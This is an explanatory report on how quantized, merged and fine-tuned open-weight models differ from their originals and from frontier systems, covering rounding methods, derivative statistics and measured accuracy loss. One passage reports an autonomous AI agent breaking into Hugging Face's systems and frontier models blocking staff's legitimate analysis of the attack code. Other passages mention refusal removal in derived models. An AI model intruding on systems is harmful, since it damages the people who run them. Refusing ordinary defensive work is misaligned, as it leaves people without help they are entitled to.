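# Quantized, merged and locally modified open-weight models: how their capability, reliability and safety differ from frontier systems

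## From the released weights to the copy that people run

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best-known examples are language models, which take in text and generate more of it, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models. Developers usually publish the model files on Hugging Face, a website where people share and download models. Anyone who has the files can compress the model, train it further, blend it with other models or remove its trained refusals. The developer does not see the modified model and cannot recall it.

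The number of public model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer review. A separate crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 at the end of February, which is consistent with that growth. Many of these repositories hold altered versions of somebody else's model.

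### From numbers to text

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers by which a neural network multiplies its inputs. A model with 31 billion parameters has 31 billion of them, and whatever it learned in training lies in their values. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and at the end it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary: the higher the score, the better that token fits as the next one. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

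p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. With three candidates scoring 5, 4 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. The software then picks the most likely token, or draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

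Each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so one different choice early on can change the rest of an answer. A small change in the weights is most likely to alter a choice when the top candidates are nearly tied. If two candidates score 4.1 and 4.0, a very small change can swap their order, but the same change would not reverse a lead of three points.

Developers train these numbers in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text and produces a model that continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In the second, post-training, developers show the model example conversations, then reward the answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse requests the developer considers harmful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in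 the *International AI Safety Report*, attribute a growing part of recent progress to techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. In a downloaded model, refusal is stored in the same 31 billion numbers as everything else, so anyone who can change those numbers can change how the model refuses.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. A surrounding program reads the model's output for commands, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and carries them out. It then adds the results to the text and calls the model again, until the job is finished or a limit is reached. A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent's program can carry out a command before anyone has read it. A wrong token can therefore cause a file to be deleted, and the model then has to continue without that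 file.

### Three things to measure, and two things to compare

Suppose someone asks a model twenty times to write a script that finds duplicate invoices in a company's accounts. If its better attempts work, the model has the capability. If nineteen of the twenty work, it is more reliable than a model that gets eleven right. Whether it refuses to write a script that forges invoices is part of its safety behaviour. A change to the weights can affect any one of these without changing the others. A compressed copy might still write a perfect script at its best, but fail more often and refuse the forgery request as before. A copy trained further on accounting data might get better at writing the duplicate-finding script and also agree to write the forgery script.

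Capability is uneven. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

Open-weight models are usually compared with frontier systems. A frontier system is a leading company's strongest served model together with the tools, filters, monitoring and updates around it. Customers have no access to the model's weights. Filters may check both their requests and the model's answers. The company can look for patterns of misuse across many conversations and close accounts. It also supplies the search engine and the machine on which code runs, and when it finds a fault, it can quickly replace the model for everyone.

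A weights file contains none of that. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the model, and has to build the rest themselves or go without. A hosting company can put filters around an open-weight model, but those filters don't apply to copies that other people download. Comparing a local copy with a frontier system therefore mixes differences in the strength of the models with differences in what surrounds them.

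An open-weight model is also less open than an open-source one. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the main definition of open source, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that weights without the training data and code do not give people enough to study and modify a system properly. In practice, people modify the weights anyway, without knowing what data and code produced them.

### The life of a released model

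A hypothetical but ordinary open-weight model has 31 billion parameters, close to the 32 billion that *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a statistical survey of open language models, names as one of the standard sizes because it suits popular hardware. The developer uploads the weights at full precision, 16 bits or two bytes each, so the download is 62 gigabytes. The weights come with a licence, a page of documentation called a model card, and a chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. This is the original version, which the developer tested.

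A 62-gigabyte model will not fit in the memory of an ordinary laptop or a gaming graphics card, so people quantize it by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values, which can be stored in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the file shrinks to about 15.5 gigabytes, plus a little for the scaling numbers used in the rounding, and a well-equipped laptop can run it.

The person who converts an open-weight model to run locally is rarely its developer. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's summer figures, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a common file format for local use. The Qwen team made 54 of them.

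Suppose a clinic wants a model that writes in its format and handles its vocabulary. It fine-tunes the original model on its records, probably with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the rest fixed. The clinic can do this on its own machines, so the records never leave the building. Governments have a similar motive. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) points to public institutions that want to adapt models on local data, under national law and on domestic hardware.

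If a developer publishes a fine-tuned version like this one, a hobbyist can merge it with two others by averaging their weights, hoping to combine their skills. Merging requires arithmetic but no training, so it takes little compute and is easy to repeat. In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped how models on Hugging Face descend from one another and found one small merged model that lists 65 parents.

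The hobbyist uploads the merge under a new name, and a stranger quantizes it again. Some information about the model is lost at each step. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared parent models with the models derived from them across 1.86 million models and found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as that of its derived model. In roughly 15% of the cases where they could compare licences, the derived model carried a different one, often looser and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Eventually someone picks the file from a menu in a desktop program or runs it on a server rented by the hour, but the developer's test results are for a version from three changes earlier.

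Corrections to a released model also often fail to reach the copies that people run. Hugging Face lets uploaders link to a newer version of a model, but Chen and colleagues found that only 0.1% of repositories had this field filled in. Deleting an upload leaves existing copies in place, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that others repackage each refusal-removed model 2.4 times on average.

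Real model families look much like the imaginary one. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of a single IBM model over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from the original, thirteen by quantization and five by fine-tuning. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tuned versions. Quantization tends to be the last step before someone runs a model, so the quantized file on a laptop may well have been made from a model that had already been altered.

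Counting chains of descent can exaggerate the depth of these family trees. Chen and colleagues report more than a million chains with an average length of six, but they count every route from an original model to a final descendant as a separate chain, so one merge with many parents multiplies the routes. Merges make up about 2% of derived models but are the most frequent operation in 48.5% of the chains. Four in five families have five members or fewer.

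People modify open-weight models mainly because of cost and hardware, followed closely by privacy and specialization. Some users also want fewer refusals, sometimes for legitimate reasons. In 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with closed frontier models, the models' safety guardrails blocked the work. According to The AI Wire, the staff finished the analysis on their own servers with a quantized version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

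### How many copies, and how anyone knows

In June 2025 Chen and colleagues found that 540,838 of the 1.82 million models on Hugging Face were derived from other models. Fine-tuning had produced 79% of them, quantization 19% and merging 2%. By August 2026 Qwen alone had 151,448 derivatives, with about 180 to 210 more added each day, according to Hugging Face's summer review as quoted by Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds of other people's models. Much of what people make from Unsloth's files is therefore two steps removed from the original release.

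Most of these repositories matter little in practice. According to summer figures reported by 华尔街见闻, 99.2% of downloads go to just 1.5% of the repositories, while 85.6% of the site's models have never reached 200 downloads. Among models of known size, those with under one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads. Many of these small models sort, search or label text rather than hold conversations.

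Derived models received 15% of the downloads that Chen and colleagues recorded. That share includes models only one step from an original, so 15% is an upper limit for models derived two or more times, at least among those whose uploaders declare a parent. Their actual share is probably well below that. When the researchers divided each chain of models into thirds, models in the first third averaged 469,382 downloads and those in the last third averaged 1,029.

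*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, which gives copies more weight. It draws on Hugging Face's internal logs, and its measure of recent use counts only downloads of models less than a year old, to filter out old models that automatic software keeps fetching. On that measure, three groups that mainly repackage and quantize other developers' models took over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. Annotators also labeled the most-downloaded models by hand. In that sample, quantized models took 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before, while merges took 1.3%. Downloading a quantized copy is therefore a normal way to obtain a recent model, while merges remain niche.

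Totals vary even more than shares because "download" has no fixed meaning. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day and report 2.2 billion for 851,000 models over five years. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files and report 2.04 billion for only about 1,500 language models between November 2023 and March 2026, though their methods section puts the total above 3 billion. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models alone had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Lambert and Brand counted 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen models over more than two years.

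Derivative counts disagree in the same way. Alibaba counts over 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about double Hugging Face's figure for the same month. Hugging Face's spring review gave a count of 113,000, or 200,000 if it included every model that merely tags Qwen. Each count may be accurate under its own definition of a derivative, but comparisons within one counting method are more useful than the totals.

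Most derivative counts rely on the base-model tag, which uploaders fill in themselves. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it on 29.6% of 1.92 million models. Many of the rest are originals, or at least unrelated to anything else on the site, but some are undeclared derivatives. Chen and colleagues checked 378 popular text models by hand and found 79 of these, nearly a third of all the derived models in the sample. If that rate held across the whole site, their count of 540,838 derivatives would be closer to 800,000, though obscure uploads may differ from popular ones in either direction. Lambert and Brand exclude GGUF and similar conversions from their derivative counts to avoid inflating the figures for fine-tuning. That suits their question, but it leaves out the files that people run on laptops.

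Download counts don't show how a model is used afterwards. A hospital that downloads a model once and installs it on five hundred machines adds one to the count. A test script that downloads the same model every night adds 365 a year, even if nobody reads the model's output.

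## Quantization: how rounding the weights changes the outputs

Quantizing a model to 4 bits rounds every weight to one of sixteen levels, the most a 4-bit code can distinguish. On short test questions, the quantized model usually scores almost as well as the original, so many people call 4-bit quantization nearly lossless. How well that description fits depends on where the software places the levels, the size of the model, the language, and what counts as a loss.

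### Rounding a group of weights

Quantization software divides the weights into groups, often of 32, 64 or 128 consecutive numbers, and handles each group separately. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, finds the smallest and largest weight in a group and spaces the levels evenly between them. For codes of b bits, the formula that Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) give in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* amounts to three steps:

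s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

q = round((w − min) / s)

ŵ = min + s × q

Here w is the original weight, s is the scale (the distance between neighbouring levels), q is the stored code, and ŵ is the reconstructed weight that the model uses. The minimum serves as the offset. The file stores a code for every weight, but only one scale and one offset per group.

If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45 and are rounded to sixteen evenly spaced levels, each of the fifteen steps between levels is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.02 lies 6.4 steps above the minimum, so it gets code 6, and the model uses −0.30 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.00 in its place. If the group also contains a single outlier of 3.00, the same fifteen steps have to cover a range of 3.30, and each step grows to 0.22. The weight of 0.02 then gets code 1, which stands for −0.08, so its error is 0.10 instead of 0.02, five times as large.

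An outlier does this only within its own group. Smaller groups therefore limit the damage, but they need more scales and offsets. In a group of 64, the codes take 256 bits, and a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset add 32 more. That makes 4.5 bits per weight, which shrinks a 31-billion-parameter model from 62 gigabytes to about 17. With groups of 32, each weight takes 5 bits, and the same model would be about 19 gigabytes.

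Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested how much the extra bits help by measuring the probability that several quantized copies assigned to their original's own replies. For Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters, the typical probability of each token fell by about 13% with groups of 64 weights and 10% with groups of 32. It did not change with an 8-bit copy.

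Some formats centre the levels on zero to avoid storing an offset. The group from −0.30 to 0.45 then needs levels from −0.45 to 0.45, which increases each step from 0.05 to 0.06. The variance of the rounding error grows with the square of the step, so it rises by 44%. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) derives this rule and shows its effect on a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the copy kept 88.4% of the original's accuracy with offsets and 82.5% without them.

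Most 4-bit copies save memory but not arithmetic, because the software converts the 4-bit codes back into 16-bit numbers just before multiplying. The copies still run faster when generating text for one user, because loading weights from memory takes most of the time, and smaller weights load faster.

### GPTQ, AWQ, GGUF and 4-bit floating point

Round-to-nearest rounds each weight independently, but a layer's output is a sum over many weights, so their rounding errors can cancel. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that uses this cancellation. The method runs sample text, known as calibration data, through the model and records the inputs X that reach each layer. It then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared change in the layer's output. It rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for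 the error.

Suppose two weights, 0.02 and 0.12, always receive the same input, so only their sum, 0.14, affects the output. With levels 0.05 apart, round-to-nearest turns them into 0.00 and 0.10, and the sum is off by 0.04. GPTQ rounds 0.02 to 0.00, adds the missing 0.02 to the other weight, and rounds the resulting 0.14 to 0.15. The second weight ends up further from its original value than under round-to-nearest, but the sum is off by only 0.01.

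AWQ protects the weights that matter most. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, to 3 bits but kept 1% of its weight channels at 16 bits. A channel here is the set of weights that multiply one input. Rounding every channel raised the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, from 10.9 to 23.5. Keeping the channels with the largest weights at 16 bits reduced it only to 22.4, but keeping those with the largest inputs at 16 bits reduced it to 11.4.

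Storing weights at two precisions slows the hardware down, so AWQ gets a similar effect by scaling. It multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. The rounding levels stay about as far apart, so the division shrinks the rounding error. In the example group, doubling 0.02 gives 0.04, which rounds to 0.05. Halving that gives 0.025, so the error is 0.005 instead of 0.02.

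GGUF files can store weights rounded in many ways. *QATFactory* (2026) describes a common variant, Q4_K, in which each small block of weights has its own scale and offset. These are also rounded, and 16-bit scales convert them back to usable values. Files labeled Q4_K_M used 5 bits per weight in Kaya's study. Some uploaders also use an importance matrix to choose the scales, so that errors in heavily used weights count more, according to *QUASAR* (2026).

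Four-bit floating point uses one bit for the sign, two for an exponent and one for a fraction. Before scaling, it can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. These values are much closer together near zero, where most weights are, than at the extremes. The formula in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) sets the scale by dividing the largest weight in a block by 6.

Two such formats are in wide use, MXFP4 and NVFP4. MXFP4 shares one scale among 32 weights, and that scale must be a power of two. For a block whose largest weight is 0.45, the ideal scale is 0.075. MXFP4 has to use either 0.0625, which cuts off everything above 0.375, or 0.125, which leaves the highest level unused. NVFP4 shares each scale among only 16 weights and isn't limited to powers of two. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) compares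 the formats on Llama-3.1-8B. With plain rounding, NVFP4 kept 98.0% of the average score on four tests and MXFP4 kept 95.6%, while evenly spaced 4-bit levels kept 97.7%.

No quantization method is best in every case. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *QDA* that, for Qwen3.5-9B, AWQ was 5.1 points more accurate than GPTQ with 4-bit weights but 12.3 points less accurate with 3-bit weights. A conversion can also fail. Kaya dropped a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B from the study because it gave the tokens of the original's replies about 11,000 times less probability than the original did. Someone who picks a file by its bit count would not know about these problems.

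### Activations and the attention cache

The software rounds weights once, before the model runs. The network computes new activations, its intermediate numbers, for each token, so the software has to round them while the model runs. Rounding activations as well as weights lets suitable chips multiply low-precision numbers directly, which reduces computation as well as memory use. In labels such as W4A16 and W4A8, the first number is the bits per weight and the second is the bits per activation.

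Activations are harder to round because a few can be up to 100 times larger than the average, and these widen the rounding steps just as the weight of 3.00 did. The problem is manageable at 8 bits. Kurtić and colleagues rounded both the weights and activations of Llama 3.1 models and found that the models lost practically no accuracy with 8-bit floating point and 1–3% per task with 8-bit integers.

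In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025), quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations with SmoothQuant lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.1% to 47.5%. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the model scored 58.5% under GPTQ and 64.8% under AWQ. The 8-bit activations probably don't explain the drop by themselves, since SmoothQuant caused no loss when the weights were also 8-bit. SmoothQuant moves outliers from the activations into the weights, which may be harmless at 8 bits but makes 4-bit rounding coarser.

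A more careful recipe can keep most of the accuracy even with 4 bits for both. Li and colleagues used an AI agent to search for such a recipe for GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model, and the result kept 98.3% of the 8-bit version's accuracy. NVIDIA's 4-bit release of the same model kept 96.9%.

The attention cache is the network's stored record of the earlier tokens in a conversation. It grows with the text, so people quantize it to fit longer conversations into memory. Rounding a weight introduces the same error for every prompt, whereas an error in the cache depends on the text and can affect every later token that draws on that part of the cache.

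### Near-ties and flipped choices

All these errors reach the user through the scores that the network gives to candidate tokens. Suppose the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Let z(1) be that token's original score, z(j) the score of a competitor, and δ the change that rounding makes to each. According to the condition in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), the choice flips exactly when, for some competitor j,

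δ(j) − δ(1) > z(1) − z(j)

The right-hand side is the margin, the top token's lead over the other token. If the margin is 0.1, the choice flips when the top token's score falls by 0.06 and the other's rises by 0.06.

If the errors behave like random noise with a typical size σ, the chance that a choice between two options with margin m flips is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 31% at a margin of 0.5σ, about 2% at 2σ, and about 0.1% at 3σ. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this on reward models, which choose between pairs of answers by scoring them. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flipped choices had margins below 2σ. In further tests, the formula predicted more flips than occurred, but the flips were still at small margins.

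Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed a rival account in which quantization systematically shrinks margins, roughly in proportion to their size. They modeled the margin after quantization as m′ = c × m + b, where m is the original margin and c is usually below one. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that their fit predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of one percentage point. Shrinking a positive margin proportionally cannot make it negative, so the flips must come from the offset b and scatter around the line.

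The formula predicted flips poorly in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which applies it to a small decision model compressed in several ways. When four layers were removed, the formula predicted that 7.6% of items would flip, but only 0.4% did. An item's original margin was a better predictor of whether it would flip. Across all the kinds of compression, the probability that a flipped item had a smaller original margin than an unflipped one was between 72% and 99%.

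The number of near-ties depends on the questions as well as the model. In the same study, margins were below one for 4% of items from the model's own family of tasks and 59% of items from public test sets. The same quantized copy can therefore have a low flip rate on one person's prompts and a high rate on another's.

Near-ties may also explain why different kinds of rounding can change similar shares of tokens. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an 8-bit attention cache changed about 40% of tokens and 4-bit AWQ weights changed 42.8%. The hypothesis, drawn from these two percentages, is that once errors are as large as the typical margins between candidate tokens, near-tied tokens flip about half the time whatever the source of the error.

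Coarser rounding can also change tokens that the original model chose confidently. Helcig and colleagues compared 4-bit rounding with and without an offset on Llama-3.1-8B. Rounding without the offset changed more tokens at every level of uncertainty. The difference was proportionally largest where the original model had been most certain, with up to three times as many tokens changed.

### How far "nearly lossless" holds

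People who call 4-bit quantization nearly lossless argue roughly that a 4-bit copy scores within a point or two of its original on standard tests, which is no more than the variation between two runs of the original. They reason that a copy with the same scores will do the same work. They conclude that the developer's test results also hold for the copy.

Quantized models with at least eight billion parameters usually score close to the originals. In 2022, Frantar and colleagues described the loss from GPTQ at 3 or 4 bits as negligible, based mainly on perplexity. Kurtić and colleagues later ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1. On an easier set of tests, 4-bit copies kept 98.7% of the original's average score at 8 billion parameters, 99.5% at 70 billion and practically all of it at 405 billion. On a harder set, they kept 96.1%, 97.4% and 98.9%.

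The newer models that Helcig and colleagues tested fit the same pattern. Ordinary 4-bit copies kept 97.6% of the average score for Qwen3-8B and between 99.1% and 99.9% for three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. But on a version of MMLU that lets the model reason before it answers, the Qwen3-8B copy fell from 71.2% to 60.0%, while its other six scores moved by less than two points.

Quantization degrades smaller models far more than larger ones. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied GPTQ to five sizes of Qwen3. They subtracted the score that guessing would earn before comparing each quantized copy with its original. Guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, so if the original scores 75% and the copy 70%, the copy has kept 45 of the 50 points above chance, or 90%. The table gives this percentage for each copy.

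| Bits in each code | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Larger models withstand rounding much better than smaller ones between 2 and 8 bits, but size makes no difference at 8 bits and hardly helps at 2. Zhou and colleagues traced the advantage of larger models to two causes: rounding adds less error relative to the signal in each layer, and later layers amplify that error less. The choice of quantization method matters most at 3 bits. Going from 4 bits to 3, performance fell by a median of 43.7 percentage points with round-to-nearest, 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ, and 5.9 with SpQR, which keeps a small share of troublesome weights at higher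 precision. Performance on common-sense questions survived 3-bit rounding better than performance on questions that needed specific knowledge or reasoning.

English scores can also understate the loss in other languages. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested 4-bit copies of small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models on the same exam in eight languages. The larger Gemma model lost 4.3 points in English, 7.1 in Swahili and 11.4 in Arabic. The larger Qwen model lost nothing in English and 7.0 points in Swahili, but gained slightly in Russian, so the pattern differs between models. Soualhi used a single 4-bit format and switched off the models' reasoning, though reasoning might have recovered part of the loss. Some of the original models also scored below chance, and a small drop from such a score is weak evidence of rounding's effect.

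At 3 bits the gap between languages is wider. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B rose by a factor of 1.35 in English and 4.37 in Arabic. Part of the damage comes from choices made by whoever quantizes the model. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that the language of the calibration text affects quality, more so for GPTQ than for AWQ, and that mixed-language text gave the lowest perplexity.

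A quantized model's change in test score can fairly be compared with the normal variation between runs. An unmodified model's results vary by about 1% when the software draws tokens at random, as most developers recommend. Helcig and colleagues kept at least 99% of the average score with as few as 3.3 bits per weight by choosing each layer's bit width separately.

A much stricter measure compares the probabilities behind the answers. It takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each candidate token and adds these up. If the original gives three candidates 72%, 27% and 1%, and the copy gives them 68%, 31% and 1%, the overlap is 68 + 27 + 1 = 96%. Llama models quantized with two advanced 4-bit methods had overlaps of 95.2% to 96.2% with their originals. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the same methods kept more than 99% of the test scores. At 96% overlap, the two models would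 choose different tokens about once in every 25, even if their random draws were matched as closely as possible. Reaching 99% overlap took roughly 5 to 6.5 bits per weight.

Many of these differences are harmless. In a test on 15 prompts, a 5.7-bit copy of Qwen3-8B had a different top token from the original at 1.9% of positions when both were given the same preceding text. The only differences reported were in style, such as synonyms and punctuation. A 4-bit copy would differ more often.

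Equal scores are weak evidence of equal behaviour, because an average can hide churn, the share of prompts on which two versions get different labels. Suppose the original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its quantized copy gets 40 of those wrong but correctly answers 40 that the original missed. Both score 80%, but 80 results have changed, a churn of 8%. This is likely when the original rates two answers to a question almost equally, because rounding the weights can then flip its choice. The original gets some of these questions right and some wrong, so the flips both gain and lose points.

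In *The Vulnerability Window*, quantizing one reward model to 4 bits changed 2.68% of its decisions but moved its accuracy by 0.34 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Individual results change even in 8-bit copies. Kaya gave three small chat models harmful requests, supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, and had another model judge whether the rest did what the request asked. The 8-bit copies received a different judgment on 3% to 10% of prompts, but overall compliance rates barely moved. Refusal needs separate treatment because some 4-bit copies did shift its rate.

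Different answers after quantization are not by themselves evidence of damage. Resampling from the original model also changes some answers, and *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measures changes caused by restarting the server with identical settings. These changes hardly matter to someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter, but they matter to a clinic that checked 500 specific prompts on the original and relies on those answers. The quantized copy may get different prompts wrong, and the clinic can't identify them from a matching average score.

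Most of this evidence also comes from single questions with single answers. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that one 4-bit agent called nonexistent tools about twice as often as the original model while finishing about as many tasks. "Nearly lossless" is a reasonable summary of average 4-bit scores on short English questions for models with at least eight billion parameters, but it does not justify applying the original model's test results to each of the quantized model's answers.

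### Models that developers release in 4 bits

Some developers round their models' weights before release. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes three such models, all mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. These sub-networks, called experts, hold most of the parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its expert weights in MXFP4. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking stores them as 4-bit integers in groups of 32, and a 2026 release from DeepSeek stores them in 4-bit floating point. OpenAI and Moonshot did not convert the router, the attention layers, or the parts that read and write tokens to 4 bits, while DeepSeek stores most of its model's other parameters in 8 bits.

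Moonshot used quantization-aware training, in which the network computes its outputs with rounded weights while training adjusts a more precise copy of them. Training can therefore correct for errors that rounding causes, whereas ordinary quantization rounds the weights after training is finished. Google also publishes models trained this way, and *QUASAR* lists GGUF versions that convert or repack their weights.

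If a developer releases a model only as a 4-bit file, that file is the original, and the developer's test results apply to it directly. Training the same model at 16 bits might have produced a stronger one, but only the developer could find out, by training both. Bit count is therefore a poor sign of how much a file has lost through quantization. Moonshot tested Kimi K2 Thinking at 4 bits, for example, whereas the developer of a 16-bit model may never have seen a 5-bit conversion made by a stranger.

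People still convert these releases to suit their software. Expanding MXFP4 weights to 16 bits makes them almost four times as large without changing their values. Rounding them again to a different set of 4-bit levels changes the values. For example, sixteen evenly spaced levels from −6 to 6 are 0.8 apart, so a weight that MXFP4 stored as 3 becomes 2.8. The new file is about the same size as the old one, but it contains an error introduced after the developer's training, which therefore could not correct it.

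## Quantized models on long reasoning and multi-step tasks

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, rounding its weights can change only that letter. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers, and a coding agent may issue more than a hundred commands, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Small changes could accumulate over so many steps, or they could have little effect on the final result because the model can still correct a wrong step later.

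Well-made 4-bit versions of current models mostly match the full-precision models' final scores on long reasoning tasks. Li and colleagues tested models on mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, allowing up to 81,920 tokens per answer. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 79.5% at full precision and 78.3% with 4-bit AWQ weights. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 74.2% to 71.8% with the best public 4-bit method.

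The choice of quantization method matters most at 3 bits, where it can determine whether a copy is usable or broken. Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.0% on competition mathematics at full precision. Its 3-bit copies scored 2.4% with AWQ, 19.3% with GPTQ and 67.5% with GSQ, a slower method that uses training to decide how to round each weight.

### Longer reasoning, lower scores

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) quantized five such models and measured the accuracy and length of their answers. The table gives averages over five test sets in mathematics, science and programming, with lengths in thousands of tokens.

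| Model | Original: accuracy | Original: length | 3-bit AWQ: accuracy | 3-bit AWQ: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.5% | 11.2 | 29.0% | 28.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.5% | 9.0 | 57.3% | 11.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.3% | 9.6 | 46.8% | 10.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.7% | 8.5 | 66.7% | 9.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 9.9 | 72.9% | 10.5 |

Every 3-bit copy produced longer outputs and scored lower than the original model. The smallest model degraded most at 3 bits, but with 4-bit weights its accuracy and output length stayed close to the original's. Across 28 combinations of model and quantization method, the copies that lost the most accuracy also tended to have the largest increases in output length.

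The smallest model got 72 of 500 mathematics problems wrong, and its 3-bit AWQ copy got 265 wrong. The researchers labeled some of these errors by hand and used GPT-5 to sort the rest, after tuning its instructions until it agreed with the human labels more than 95% of the time. In 19 of the original model's errors, the correct answer appeared in the working, but the model went on to try other approaches and never gave it as the final answer. The same happened in 139 of the copy's errors, or 52%.

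This pattern suggests that the extra reasoning causes mistakes, but a model that has already gone wrong may also just write more. To test this, Lotfi and colleagues listed 50 tokens that signal hesitation or a change of direction, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". At every generation step, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the scores of those tokens, which made the model less likely to start a new line of reasoning. If the extra length were only a result of mistakes, shortening the answers would not make them more accurate.

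The copy's average answer shrank from 23,400 tokens to 12,900, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%. Errors in which the model passed over a correct answer fell from 139 to 58. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Raising the scores of the hesitation tokens made answers much longer and less accurate. The extra length therefore causes some of the errors.

Longer answers do not cause most of the lost points. Quantization had lowered this model's score on the mathematics test by 38.6 points, and the penalty recovered 14.2 of them, a little over a third. That share overstates the benefit, because the reported score for each copy is the best from several penalty strengths, and the penalty also helped the unquantized models. For the four larger models, it raised the average accuracy of the 3-bit AWQ copies by less than one point. Length alone also cannot explain the Llama model's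 loss of 14.5 points, since its answers grew by only 5%.

Rounding changed the model's probabilities most at hesitation words and least at mathematical symbols. Hesitation words tend to occur where the original model is already uncertain about the next token, which fits the near-tie explanation. A quantized copy may therefore do the algebra as before but start again more often.

A 4-bit copy can develop a similar fault that a quick comparison misses. Li and colleagues also used their recipe-searching AI agent on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. One candidate looked promising because its next-token probabilities were 30% closer to the original's than those of a standard GPTQ copy. When the agent had it write full answers to hard problems, 12 of 191 answers hit the length limit, compared with 3 for the original. Most of the 12 were programming answers that repeated the same debugging steps. If both versions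 were equally likely to hit the limit, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% or 4% of the time.

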